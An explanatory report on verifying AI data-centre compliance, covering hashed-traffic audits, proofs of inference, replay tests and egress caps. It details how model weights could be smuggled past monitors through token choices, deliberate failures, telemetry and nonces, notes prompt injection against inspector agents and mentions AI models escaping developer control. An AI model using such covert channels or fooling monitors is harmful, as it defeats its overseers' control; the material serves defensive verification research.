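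The instructor withholds the Prover's claimed result from the executor, because a sabotaged executor that knew the result could return it without doing the work. For example, the manifest may include a sample of the numbers inside the model at the moment it finished an answer. The instructor gives the executor the model, the prompt and the answer, but not this sample. The executor has to run the model to obtain the numbers, and the instructor compares them with the sample.

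The instructor could withhold the answer instead, but the executor would then have to generate it again one token at a time. An executor that has the answer can process all its tokens in a single pass, which is much faster.

Withholding the result is less effective if the Prover has sabotaged the executor beforehand. The Prover supplies the inputs to the replay, so it could hide the expected numbers in them for the executor to find. Using executors from several suppliers would make this harder.

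### How many hashes to check

Replaying everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the Verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false, meaning that the Prover cannot match them to work it has declared. A randomly chosen record is then sound with probability 1 − *p*. If the Verifier chooses *n* records independently, the probability that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

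*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the Verifier checks 3,000, then

*P* = 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95.

The total amount of traffic does not appear in the formula. Opinion polls work in the same way, since their accuracy depends on how many people they ask and hardly at all on the size of the country. For 95 per cent confidence, the Verifier needs about 3/*p* checks. Cankaya gives these examples:

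| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | False share that a clean audit rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | Above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% | Above 0.03% |

The replays should take little compute. Even if each hash mixed tokens from 150 conversations, checking 3,000 hashes would involve only 450,000 conversations. At 2,000 tokens each, that would be 900 million tokens, as many as the SeGaDev paper's example site produces in 4.5 seconds.

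The formula assumes that the Prover cannot predict which records the Verifier will choose, and that every check recognises a false record. If the checks catch only half of the false records, *p* is in effect halved and the Verifier needs about 6,000 checks for the same confidence. The formula also covers only recorded traffic, so a clean audit cannot show whether any data went around the gateway.

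The example site sends out about 3,500 terabytes a day, so a rate of 0.1 per cent amounts to 3.5 terabytes. A one-terabyte model would be only 0.03 per cent of the day's traffic. If the Prover sent one out in a day, 3,000 checks of that day's hashes would have a 58 per cent chance of hitting part of it, and 10,000 checks would have a 94 per cent chance. Sending the model slowly over a year would not help the Prover if the Verifier made the same number of checks every day, because the total number of checks would rise in proportion as each day's share of the model fell.

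Random checks are very unlikely to catch a single short violation, such as one conversation in which a model helps someone design a weapon. If the answer were 1,000 tokens long and each token fell under a different hash, 3,000 checks would have about a one in 38,000 chance of finding any of it that day. The Verifier would need another reason to check that conversation, such as a tip from an informant. The record would then be valuable, because the Prover could not alter the conversation without breaking the match with its hashes.

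### Screening the content

Some rules are easy to check. For example, an auditor can use a model's hash to check whether it is on the approved list. Judging what someone used the model for is much harder, and simple keyword filters are easy to evade. Cankaya therefore suggests using "inspector agents", AI systems that examine the evidence and give a verdict.

Hausenloy and Li have built an auditor from Anthropic's model Claude. In a demonstration, it used measurements such as power and temperature to tell whether a model was being trained or answering questions, and to classify models by size, but it did not assess what the answers were for. Anthropic's system Clio analyses the content of conversations with Claude. It shows staff only high-level summaries and has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has deliberately not connected it to automatic enforcement.

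*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system closer to what a treaty would need. A language model examines one party's private files on behalf of another and can answer each question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer conveys at most two bits. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, so rival states would have to move it onto their own separate machines.

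An inspector agent has to read text that a hostile party may have written. That text could contain instructions to approve whatever follows, an attack known as prompt injection. False alarms could also outnumber real violations. If 0.1 per cent of answers break the rules, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three violations, but a screening program that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent answers would also flag about 30 of those. The auditing environment would therefore need a second, more careful examination before it released an adverse verdict.

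### Three ways a challenge can fail

Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which a challenge can end early:

| What goes wrong | What it may mean | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The data are missing or do not match the hash | The Prover deleted or altered them, or its storage failed | The Prover fails the challenge outright |
| The data match, but replay gives a different result | The Prover described the work falsely, or there was a technical fault | An investigation |
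| The separate systems disagree | One of them has a fault, or someone has sabotaged it | No verdict leaves, and an investigation begins |

Evidence of a banned use is a different matter, because the procedure has then worked and the systems can agree on an adverse verdict.

The Verifier's machine could also cause disagreements on purpose to leak information, as with missing hashes, so Cankaya would limit these faults too.

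### Cheating or malfunction

Cankaya uses the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to illustrate the danger of escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. The system overview leaves the content of an investigation partly to political decisions, but technical tests could confirm or rule out many innocent explanations for such evidence.

The Prover might blame a mismatched hash on a single bit that flipped in storage. The auditors can test this by flipping each bit of the data in turn and hashing the result. A hash over 150 frames of 200 bytes covers 240,000 bits, so the test would take seconds. If one version matches, the auditors have recovered the original data and the Prover was telling the truth. The Prover cannot easily blame the gateway for a wrong hash, because the Prover's own equipment checked every hash as it went out.

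Missing data are harder to handle, because a Prover can break a disk on purpose. Excusing even very small losses would be risky. A one-terabyte model is less than a millionth of what the example site sends in a year, so a Prover allowed to lose one record in a million could delete all trace of the model's theft. It would be safer to require copies in several places, making accidental loss of all of them very unlikely, and to count any complete loss as a failure.

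If the replay gives a different result from the record, the auditors can first check whether the three systems agree. If they do, the problem probably lies in the Prover's original computation or in the description of that computation. The auditors could then challenge other work from the same machines. A faulty chip or a wrongly recorded software version should also affect unrelated customers' jobs, whereas errors confined to a few large files would look suspicious. But a careful Prover could imitate a faulty chip by also corrupting some unrelated jobs, so the parties would still need a limit on unexplained mismatches, low enough that the affected traffic could not hide anything important.

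### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the auditing environment unnecessary. They let the Prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In Cankaya's notation, the Prover shows that it knows a secret *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is a public calculation, *x* a public input and *y* a public output. With a language model, *w* could be the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and *C* the steps that turn a prompt *x* into an answer *y*. The Verifier would still choose hashes at random, but would receive proofs instead of having its own computers examine the data. Cankaya treats this as a fallback until the technology matures.

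Early proofs were slow. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, assuming a separate proof for each token. An audit can take much less computation because the answer already exists, so one pass can cover all of it. On that basis, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day.

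Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which keeps the model's weights secret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it processes about 110 tokens a second with a 400-billion-parameter Meta model on one Nvidia H100. This takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The other new system, described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents.

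At these speeds, FlashProve could process 3,000 texts of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours on one H100. Sable could prove 3,000 texts of 4,096 tokens in a day on four GPUs, for less than $200. If each hash mixed tokens from 150 conversations, the work could be up to 150 times greater, which would still use only a small part of a large site's capacity.

The bigger obstacle is that neither system proves exactly what a treaty would require. Someone checking a FlashProve proof needs the prompt and the answer, whereas the Verifier must see only a hash. The proof would also have to show that the hidden text matches that hash. Solberg has built a component that proves steps of the hash function BLAKE3 in a few microseconds each, which suggests that this addition need not take much computation. Another proof would have to cover the screening program, because showing that an approved model wrote an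 answer doesn't show that the use was legal.

Each system also has its own limits. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens of context and does not cover random sampling, which chatbots often use to vary their answers. It also reveals the model's architecture, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, according to Infobae. Solberg points out that each proof checks only the last token by default. Sable covers whole answers, including random sampling, but is not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights, so an audit of 3,000 answers a day would expose them within a week.

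Both systems prove calculations done in whole numbers, while AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, which involves rounding. The Prover would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version of its model. In Solberg's tests with the 32-billion-parameter model, this version agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86 per cent of the time. On a busy server, it generated answers at 79 per cent of the speed of a standard compressed version.

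A narrower use, proving which version of a model is running, may come sooner. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a verification workshop thought this was both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It would let an auditor confirm that customers are getting the same model that outside evaluators tested.

Other methods need less computation but reveal more to the checker. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the Prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then reveals a few that the checker selects. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. But the Prover has to reveal some of the model's weights each time, so this method would be better suited to checks by computers inside the auditing environment than to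 checks by a rival outside it.

Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. Training runs for leading models process trillions of tokens, so auditors could prove only a tiny sample of the work.

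## Data hidden in model outputs and in failures

Auditors who replay an answer accept it if the declared model could have produced it. But a model can often produce several slightly different answers to the same prompt, so a Prover can hide a message in the choice among them and still pass the audit. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to be by far the largest channel left through the SeGaDev once it has cleaned the packet headers and fixed the packets' timing and order.

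### Why two honest runs can disagree

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler uses these scores to pick a token partly at random, so a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number from which a computer generates a fixed sequence. Auditors who know the seed can reproduce those numbers exactly.

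The scores are harder to repeat. AI chips round off after nearly every calculation, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of prompts that the chip processes together. On a busy server the batch size changes constantly. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters always picked the highest-scoring token and still gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs.

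Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Tomorrow will be". A common type of sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. "Mild" scores 4.10 and receives 0.50, while "sunny" scores 3.90 and receives 0.71, so "sunny" wins by 4.61 to 4.60. On the auditors' chips, rounding lowers the score of "sunny" by 0.02, and "mild" wins instead. Because this mismatch can occur when the Prover is honest, the auditors have to accept either word. A dishonest Prover could pick whichever word suited its message, conveying one bit.

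### Could this token be honest?

Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, measures how far the recorded token trails the one that the auditors' replay selects:

δ = (*s*₁ + *T* × *g*₁) − (*s*₂ + *T* × *g*₂).

Here *s* is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. The first bracket is for the auditors' token and the second for the recorded one. In the example, with *T* = 1, the gap is 4.60 − 4.59 = 0.01. Rounding easily explains a gap that small but could hardly explain a gap of 3.

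The method's designers wanted to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper version of a model. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. Within 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. It was less sensitive when the checker had to allow for several types of chip, and in that case it was poor at distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 with the largest model.

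The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the model's internal numbers and can detect the same compression from two tokens. However, it does not check the sampler, so a Prover could write any text, run the declared model over it and produce matching samples. This method therefore cannot rule out hidden messages.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the token test to calculate how much data an attacker could hide. In its scenario, the attacker has taken over a company's AI servers and wants to smuggle out a model inside ordinary answers. A separate, trusted server replays a random selection of the answers with the recorded seeds and estimates how likely it is that rounding alone could have put each recorded token first.

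That estimate is imperfect, because about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from one Qwen model looked as suspicious as possible. The team therefore added a second check, based on each token's rank before the sampler adds random numbers. An unlikely token is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, for example in the first eight, and "dangerous" otherwise. All other tokens are "safe".

If the test would accept *n* different tokens at some point in an answer, the choice among them can convey at most log2(*n*) bits. A suspicious token from the top eight can carry at most three bits. Adding up these limits gives an upper bound on the hidden data, whatever encoding the attacker uses.

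The team tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was below 0.5 per cent of the capacity without verification, while the test wrongly labelled 0.01 per cent of honest tokens as dangerous. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through one terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

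The factor of 200 somewhat overstates the benefit of the defence, because it compares the ceiling with the capacity of an attacker who can send any token. Such an attacker's answers would be gibberish that even a crude filter would notice. An attacker who wants readable text is limited by how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model is choosing among six or seven equally likely tokens, the attacker can hide about 2.7 bits per token, and replay reduces that capacity only about thirtyfold.

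The result also depends on who controls the seeds. A Prover who could try many seeds and keep the most convenient answer could hide a message in it, and replay would reproduce that answer perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume trusted random numbers and a limit on retries. In a treaty, the two sides could generate the seeds with the kind of coin-flip protocol the SeGaDev uses for packet headers. Neither team tested speculative decoding, a common technique for generating answers faster, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them.

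### Forty megabits per second

Cankaya and colleagues apply this result to a very large site. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses from 151,936 tokens, so an unchecked token can carry at most log2(151,936) ≈ 17 bits. Half a per cent of that is a little under 0.1 bits. For 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden capacity is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10^12 bits, so it could leave the site in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days for a model of the same size because their hypothetical company sends out much less text. Assuming four bytes per token, the treaty site would output about 140 times as much.

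The estimate assumes the worst case, in which every GPU runs at full speed all the time and the Prover uses all the answers. If the Prover could use only a tenth of them, the capacity would fall to 4 megabits per second and the transfer would take about 23 days. A hacker might well face such a limit, since outsiders normally see only the answers sent to their own accounts. A Prover that runs the front-end machine can read every answer, so its capacity is more likely to be limited by idle GPUs than by lack of access.

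Better control of the random numbers would also help. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 per cent of tokens leave a real choice, usually between two candidates. If the sending server could not look ahead at the random numbers and the receiver never learned the seed, the server could hide at most roughly 0.02 bits per token. They warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties between candidates than usual.

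| Assumption | Hidden capacity | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| No replay, any token allowed | 6.8 gigabits per second | 20 minutes |
| No replay, readable text | 1.1 gigabits per second | 2 hours |
| Replay, all answers usable | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
| Replay, a tenth of answers usable | 4 megabits per second | 23 days |
| Replay, all answers usable, secret seeds | 8 megabits per second | 12 days |

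### Telling a pattern from noise

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce about 300 false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the results from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. It wrongly flagged nearly every honest server within 250 answers.

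Their alternative first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. In their tests, 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of honest tokens failed to match, and between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. The test then keeps a running total of evidence, which grows when large mismatches appear more often than they do in honest answers. The threshold for accusing a server keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest one below 1 per cent, however long monitoring continues.

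When the attacker did not know the seed, this test caught every simulated attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could imitate honest errors much better, and some channels carrying a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, the site with 200,000 GPUs could send out a terabyte in about eight days. Auditors would check far more than 250 answers, but that may not help with a noisy model, because the attack can stay below the normal error rate.

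The test also needs a sample of answers known to be honest. A treaty's auditors would lack one, just as they would lack a sample of innocent packet timings. They could instead run the declared model themselves, though they would have to reproduce the Prover's hardware and software closely. If they can do that well enough, they may not need a statistical test.

### Repeating the rounding errors

*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes between determinism, where a machine always repeats its own result, and bitwise reproducibility, where different machines agree to the last bit. A Verifier can use deterministic systems if it has the same type of chip as the Prover, but with reproducible systems it can use its own type of chip.

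Determinism is already common. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models from Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and others on rented Nvidia chips, using standard software and no special settings. Repeated runs under the same conditions were identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The number of other prompts in the batch could affect the result, but their contents never did.

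The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Their software let parallel calculations add to a running total in whatever order they finished, so the result varied from run to run. Different software solved the problem for one of these models.

To make exact replay possible, the Prover would have to record

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how it divided the model among chips
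- all software versions
- the batch size at every step

It would also have to record the seed and sampling settings. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step, so the record would be small.

That list may be too short for a commercial service. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer one that includes driver versions, the order of requests and the state of any cache that reuses calculations from earlier prompts. According to the paper, even these details do not guarantee an exact match.

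Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so that auditors would not need the Prover's type of chip. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values checked in one part of the network for a 4,000-token text. It also reproduced the complete model on texts of up to 250 tokens. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes another system that reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplication on ordinary processors, and it needs to be told only which GPU did the original work.

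Imitation is slow, but the auditors need to check only a sample. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 conversations a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This assumes that imitation takes ten times as much work as the plain calculation, a ratio Cankaya considers a minimum.

The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no new kinds of arithmetic, which is encouraging but does not show that the program would work on it. The program also covers only Nvidia chips, fails on some very short texts on the H100, and does not handle training.

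With exact replay, auditing an answer would be a simple pass or fail, and a single wrong token would need an explanation. But the Prover would still choose the conditions. If it picked a batch size for its effect on the rounding and recorded it truthfully, the replay would match.

### Arithmetic that ignores the batch

Engineers can remove this freedom by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on an AI chip. Batch-invariant kernels produce the same result for a prompt whatever else the chip is processing. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20 per cent for an earlier set of these kernels from the company Thinking Machines Lab. At a site as expensive as Colossus 1, that would be like leaving almost $2 billion of equipment idle.

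*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large commercial model, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for the entire system, which DeepSeek says add minimal overhead. The company wanted them for reasons unrelated to treaties, such as finding bugs. The report is the best evidence that exact replay could work at full scale, though the overhead may be larger on other companies' models and chips.

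Another option is to keep the shape of every batch fixed, as *BlockLock* (2026) does. Its tests compare the model's raw scores as well as its tokens, because two runs can produce the same tokens from different scores. For auditors whose chips differ from the Prover's, *Verde* (2025) provides replacement operations that add numbers in the same order on any hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) is more restrictive and allows only one generation of GPU.

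Batch-invariant kernels remove evidence that the Verifier could use. With ordinary kernels, rounding errors can reveal that the Prover reported the wrong batch size, perhaps because it was running undeclared work alongside customers' prompts. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require kernels whose results do depend on whatever the Verifier wants to check. The parties would then have to decide whether they were more worried about messages hidden in the answers or undeclared work hidden in the batch.

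### Letting the gateway pick the words

If exact replay proves impractical, the gateway could make the random choice of each token itself. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the data centre could send the gateway the scores of about 50 top-scoring tokens at each step. The gateway would pick one and send its choice back so the model could continue.

The gateway could also add noise to the scores, just enough to mask rounding errors. A Prover who changed a score slightly would then only slightly change the odds of a word appearing, instead of determining which of two words appears. This works only if the Prover cannot predict the gateway's random numbers. The Prover could still make larger changes to the scores, so auditors would need a record of the scores to compare with a replay.

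The designers estimate that the exchange would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. Each GPU would send roughly 400 kilobytes of scores per second, which is little for a modern link. But 200,000 GPUs would together send 640 gigabits per second, about as much as all the streamed answers, so storing the scores could double the size of the Prover's archive.

Nobody has demonstrated this scheme or measured how the noise would affect answer quality. The scheme would also make the gateway more complicated, because the gateway would have to take part in generating every sentence. A fault in the gateway would then stop the model from writing.

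Rinberg and colleagues also propose a variant that needs no exchange with a gateway. When several tokens look acceptable, the company's own server would choose among them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This should leave less freedom to hide data in the choice of tokens, but rounding could still affect which tokens count as acceptable, and the team has not tested the variant.

### Failures as messages

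A Prover can also send information by not finishing an answer. If a server appears to break down after the 3,127th token, the number 3,127 could be a message, and replay can't show whether the breakdown was real.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the size of this channel from Meta's training of Llama 3, during which 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one for every 50,000 hours of GPU time, or 96 a day for 200,000 GPUs. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the choice of where to stop conveys at most log2(8,000) ≈ 13 bits. The total is then

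96 × 13 ≈ 1,250 bits per day,

about as much as a text message of 150 characters. A one-terabyte model would take more than 17 million years.

This figure leaves out the information conveyed by the choice of which answer to interrupt. The site produces about 3.5 × 10^13 tokens a day, and a Prover watching from the front-end machine could see a failure at any of them. Each failure could then convey up to 45 bits, and 96 failures could convey nearly 4,000 bits, allowing for the lack of labels to show their order. This is still tiny, but enough for more than a dozen 256-bit encryption keys.

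A bigger problem is that the estimate counts only hardware failures, and uses figures from training because the designers found none for serving customers. Software errors and dropped connections also cut answers short. If one answer in 10,000 failed for any reason and answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the site would have about 3.5 million failures a day. At 10 bits each, these could carry around 4 megabytes. The capacity therefore depends mostly on how many unfinished answers the agreement allows.

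Auditors can count these failures in the recorded traffic and investigate an unusual rate. This takes almost no resources, but nobody has published a normal rate to compare against. The designers also suggest that the gateway could interrupt some answers at random, making the interruptions look exactly like real faults. These false failures would make the Prover's message harder to read, but the Prover could still get it through by repeating it enough times. Ten false failures for every hardware failure would spoil only about a thousand answers a day out of tens of billions, but matching a high rate of software errors would annoy many more customers.

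### Temperatures, timestamps and request numbers

The SeGaDev paper lists several kinds of data that leave a data centre besides model outputs and faults: chip temperatures, fan speeds, power readings, precise timestamps and nonces (random numbers that software uses only once). The gateway hashes all of these, but auditors cannot recompute them as they can a model's answer.

Suppose each of 200,000 chips reported its temperature every second, and any of eight values would look normal. Each reading could carry three hidden bits, for a total of 600,000 bits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in about five months. If the site instead sent one average per minute for each of its roughly 800 pods, the capacity would be only 40 bits per second.

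Random numbers could leak much more. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the site completes 400,000 answers a second. If the Prover chose a 128-bit request number for each one, these numbers could carry 51 megabits of hidden data per second, more than the answers themselves could hide. An easy way to prevent this is for the Prover to derive each request number from the jointly generated seed, so that the auditors can recalculate it.

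No such trick exists for temperatures. Cankaya and colleagues instead rely on rules limiting how much uncheckable data may leave, which auditors can enforce by measuring the amount in the hashed traffic. An operator could also keep detailed diagnostics inside the building for on-site staff, but engineers elsewhere would then find it harder to diagnose faults.

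## Holding back outputs until they are checked

The SeGaDev hashes each payload and forwards it before any examination. In the wider verification system that Cankaya outlines, the Verifier likewise challenges hashes after the corresponding data have left. Auditors can therefore discover that a Prover sent out a forbidden model, but by then the Prover has the model elsewhere. A stricter gateway would hold each payload until it passed a check.

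### When finding out later is not enough

Random audits may deter a Prover from sending out a secretly trained model. But if the Prover sends one out anyway, it can copy the model to other sites within hours, and the audit can only establish what happened.

Deterrence is even weaker against thieves. A foreign intelligence service that steals a company's model may not mind if the company finds out a week later, and the company cannot make the model secret again. It is also unclear what later penalty would deter an AI model from trying to escape its developer's control. Blocking is most valuable in these cases, where the loss is permanent and later penalties are unlikely to deter the culprit.

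Cankaya's design for the auditing environment holds back each verdict until the separate computers agree on it. This is practical because verdicts are tiny and can be delayed, but applying the same rule to everything a data centre sends out is much harder.

### TrustGuard

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*, worked out how to do this for ordinary programs. In their system, TrustGuard, the small checker between the untrusted processor and the outside world is a chip called the Sentry. Output leaves in four steps:

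1. The processor sends the Sentry a running record of the result of every instruction.
2. The Sentry repeats each calculation and compares the results.
3. It also checks the data that the processor read from memory, using fingerprints arranged in a hash tree. The top of the tree stays inside the Sentry, so the processor cannot change the memory unnoticed.
4. Any output waits in a buffer until every check it depends on has succeeded.

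The Sentry can be slower and simpler than the processor because it has the processor's claimed results. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. The processor has to finish the addition before it can start the doubling. The Sentry can check both steps at once by using the claimed sum to check the doubling. If the claimed sum is wrong, the check on the addition will fail anyway.

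In simulations with a 2-gigahertz processor and a 1-gigahertz Sentry, TrustGuard slowed 15 test programs by 15.2 per cent on average. The slowdown rose to 41.6 per cent when the Sentry could check only two instructions at a time instead of eight. Output left about 56 nanoseconds late, 50 of which were spent sending data between the two chips. The system used 41 per cent more energy, while running a complete second processor would have added at least 100 per cent.

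Zhang and colleagues also built the Sentry on a reconfigurable chip, mainly to measure its complexity. The Sentry's code was less than half as long as the code for a simple processor they used for comparison.

TrustGuard guarantees only that an approved program ran correctly. If the program has a flaw that lets an attacker extract secrets, the Sentry will still confirm and release the result. The design does not deal with messages hidden in timing, energy use or deliberate failures, and it assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the Sentry. In a treaty version, the Prover would own the building, so the Sentry would need the same guards and inspections as the gateway.

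The bigger difficulty is scale. TrustGuard checks a single processor core, and its designers considered it infeasible to send enough data to a separate Sentry for each core of a larger processor. An AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about 500,000 times as many as a 2-gigahertz core that completes one instruction per cycle. A checker that recorded and repeated every operation would therefore have to be about as powerful as the AI chip, which would make it too complex to trust.

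Zhang and colleagues suggest checking results instead of every step. Some programs that solve hard logic problems also produce a proof that a much simpler program can verify. Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same for language models, but producing them takes too much computation for this purpose. Anthropic's FlashProve handles 110 tokens a second on each H100. The example site in the SeGaDev paper has 100,000 chips and produces 200 million tokens a second, so FlashProve would need about 1.8 million H100s to keep up.

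### Replaying every answer

The remaining option is to run the declared model again on each prompt and release the answer only if the replay matches it. The table compares this with auditing a sample later. Its figures are rough calculations for the example site. They assume that replaying an answer takes as long as generating it, that each token takes 30 milliseconds, and that the auditors check 3,000 hashes a day, each covering parts of 150 conversations of 2,000 tokens.

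| | Sample audited later | Every answer checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output replayed | 0.005% | 100% |
| Extra AI chips for one replay | About 5 | About 100,000 |
| Extra AI chips if three parties each replay | About 16 | About 300,000 |
| Added wait for the first words of a 1,000-token answer | 10 to 20 milliseconds | About 30 seconds, plus the check |

Replay should be faster than this in practice, because the checking chips already have the answer. But even if it were five times as fast, replaying everything once would take 20,000 extra chips, and replaying it three times would take 60,000. At a site as expensive as Colossus 1, 20,000 chips would cost almost $1 billion.

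The gateway could shorten the wait by releasing the answer in pieces. With pieces of 100 tokens, a user would wait about three seconds plus the time for the check, and would then receive a paragraph at a time. The checking computers would have to store the state of every open conversation, which takes a lot of memory. An AI agent that sends hundreds of short requests to outside tools would be delayed more than a chatbot user, because each request would wait for its own check.

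Rounding errors also matter more when a failed check blocks the answer. At the false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token that Rinberg and colleagues measured, a 1,000-token answer would have a chance of

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

of containing at least one false alarm. Auditors can investigate these in a small sample, but no company could run a chatbot that withheld nearly one honest answer in ten. Checking every answer before release therefore requires exact replay, or a much more forgiving test that leaves more room for hidden data.

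One compromise would be to hold back only large files, such as finished models. Data centres rarely export these, and a delay of several hours would do little harm. The Prover could send them over a separate cable with its own checking station, while chatbot answers would leave immediately and face random audits later. This would stop the simplest way of smuggling a model out, but the audits would still have to catch a Prover that disguised pieces of the model as answers.

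### Limits on outgoing data

Capping outgoing traffic is much simpler than checking outputs, because a cap limits only the amount of data that leaves and doesn't require examining it. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while many legitimate messages are tiny, so a low enough cap makes stealing them slow without disrupting ordinary work.

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data, which it calls "egress bandwidth controls", in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules called AI Safety Level 3. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as preliminary, and as more experimental than the company's other new security measures. Anthropic expected the limits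 eventually to become so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

The company also found that setting the caps improved its ability to detect intrusions, because staff had to work out what data was leaving and why. A treaty would benefit from the same exercise.

Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not states that target the company specifically. It also trusts its own staff to set and enforce the cap. A Verifier cannot trust the Prover to do this, but could insist on a physical limit, such as an outside link too slow to carry more than the agreed amount.

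A cap protects a busy chatbot site much less than a research cluster, because the site has to be able to send out all its answers. Even if the gateway let out nothing except tokens, a simple calculation for the example site, based on 17 bits for each freely chosen token, gives

2 × 10^8 tokens per second × 17 bits = 3.4 × 10^9 bits per second.

A one-terabyte model could then leak out in about 40 minutes. A filter for readable text would increase the time to about four hours. At the leakage rate that Cankaya and colleagues use, adding replay would increase it to four or five days.

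For a cap alone to make the theft take a year, it would have to limit the site's output to about 250,000 bits per second, or roughly 15,000 tokens per second. One of DeepSeek's servers produces about that much. Caps are therefore a strong defence for sites that store or train weights and need to send out little data, but a large chatbot site also needs checks on the content of its answers.

### Buildings designed to keep models in

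RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a new kind of data centre for running trained models under attack from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connected by data diodes and a small set of permitted protocols. Mathematical proofs would be used to verify these protocols and the most sensitive components, and the facility would leave out any feature it doesn't need.

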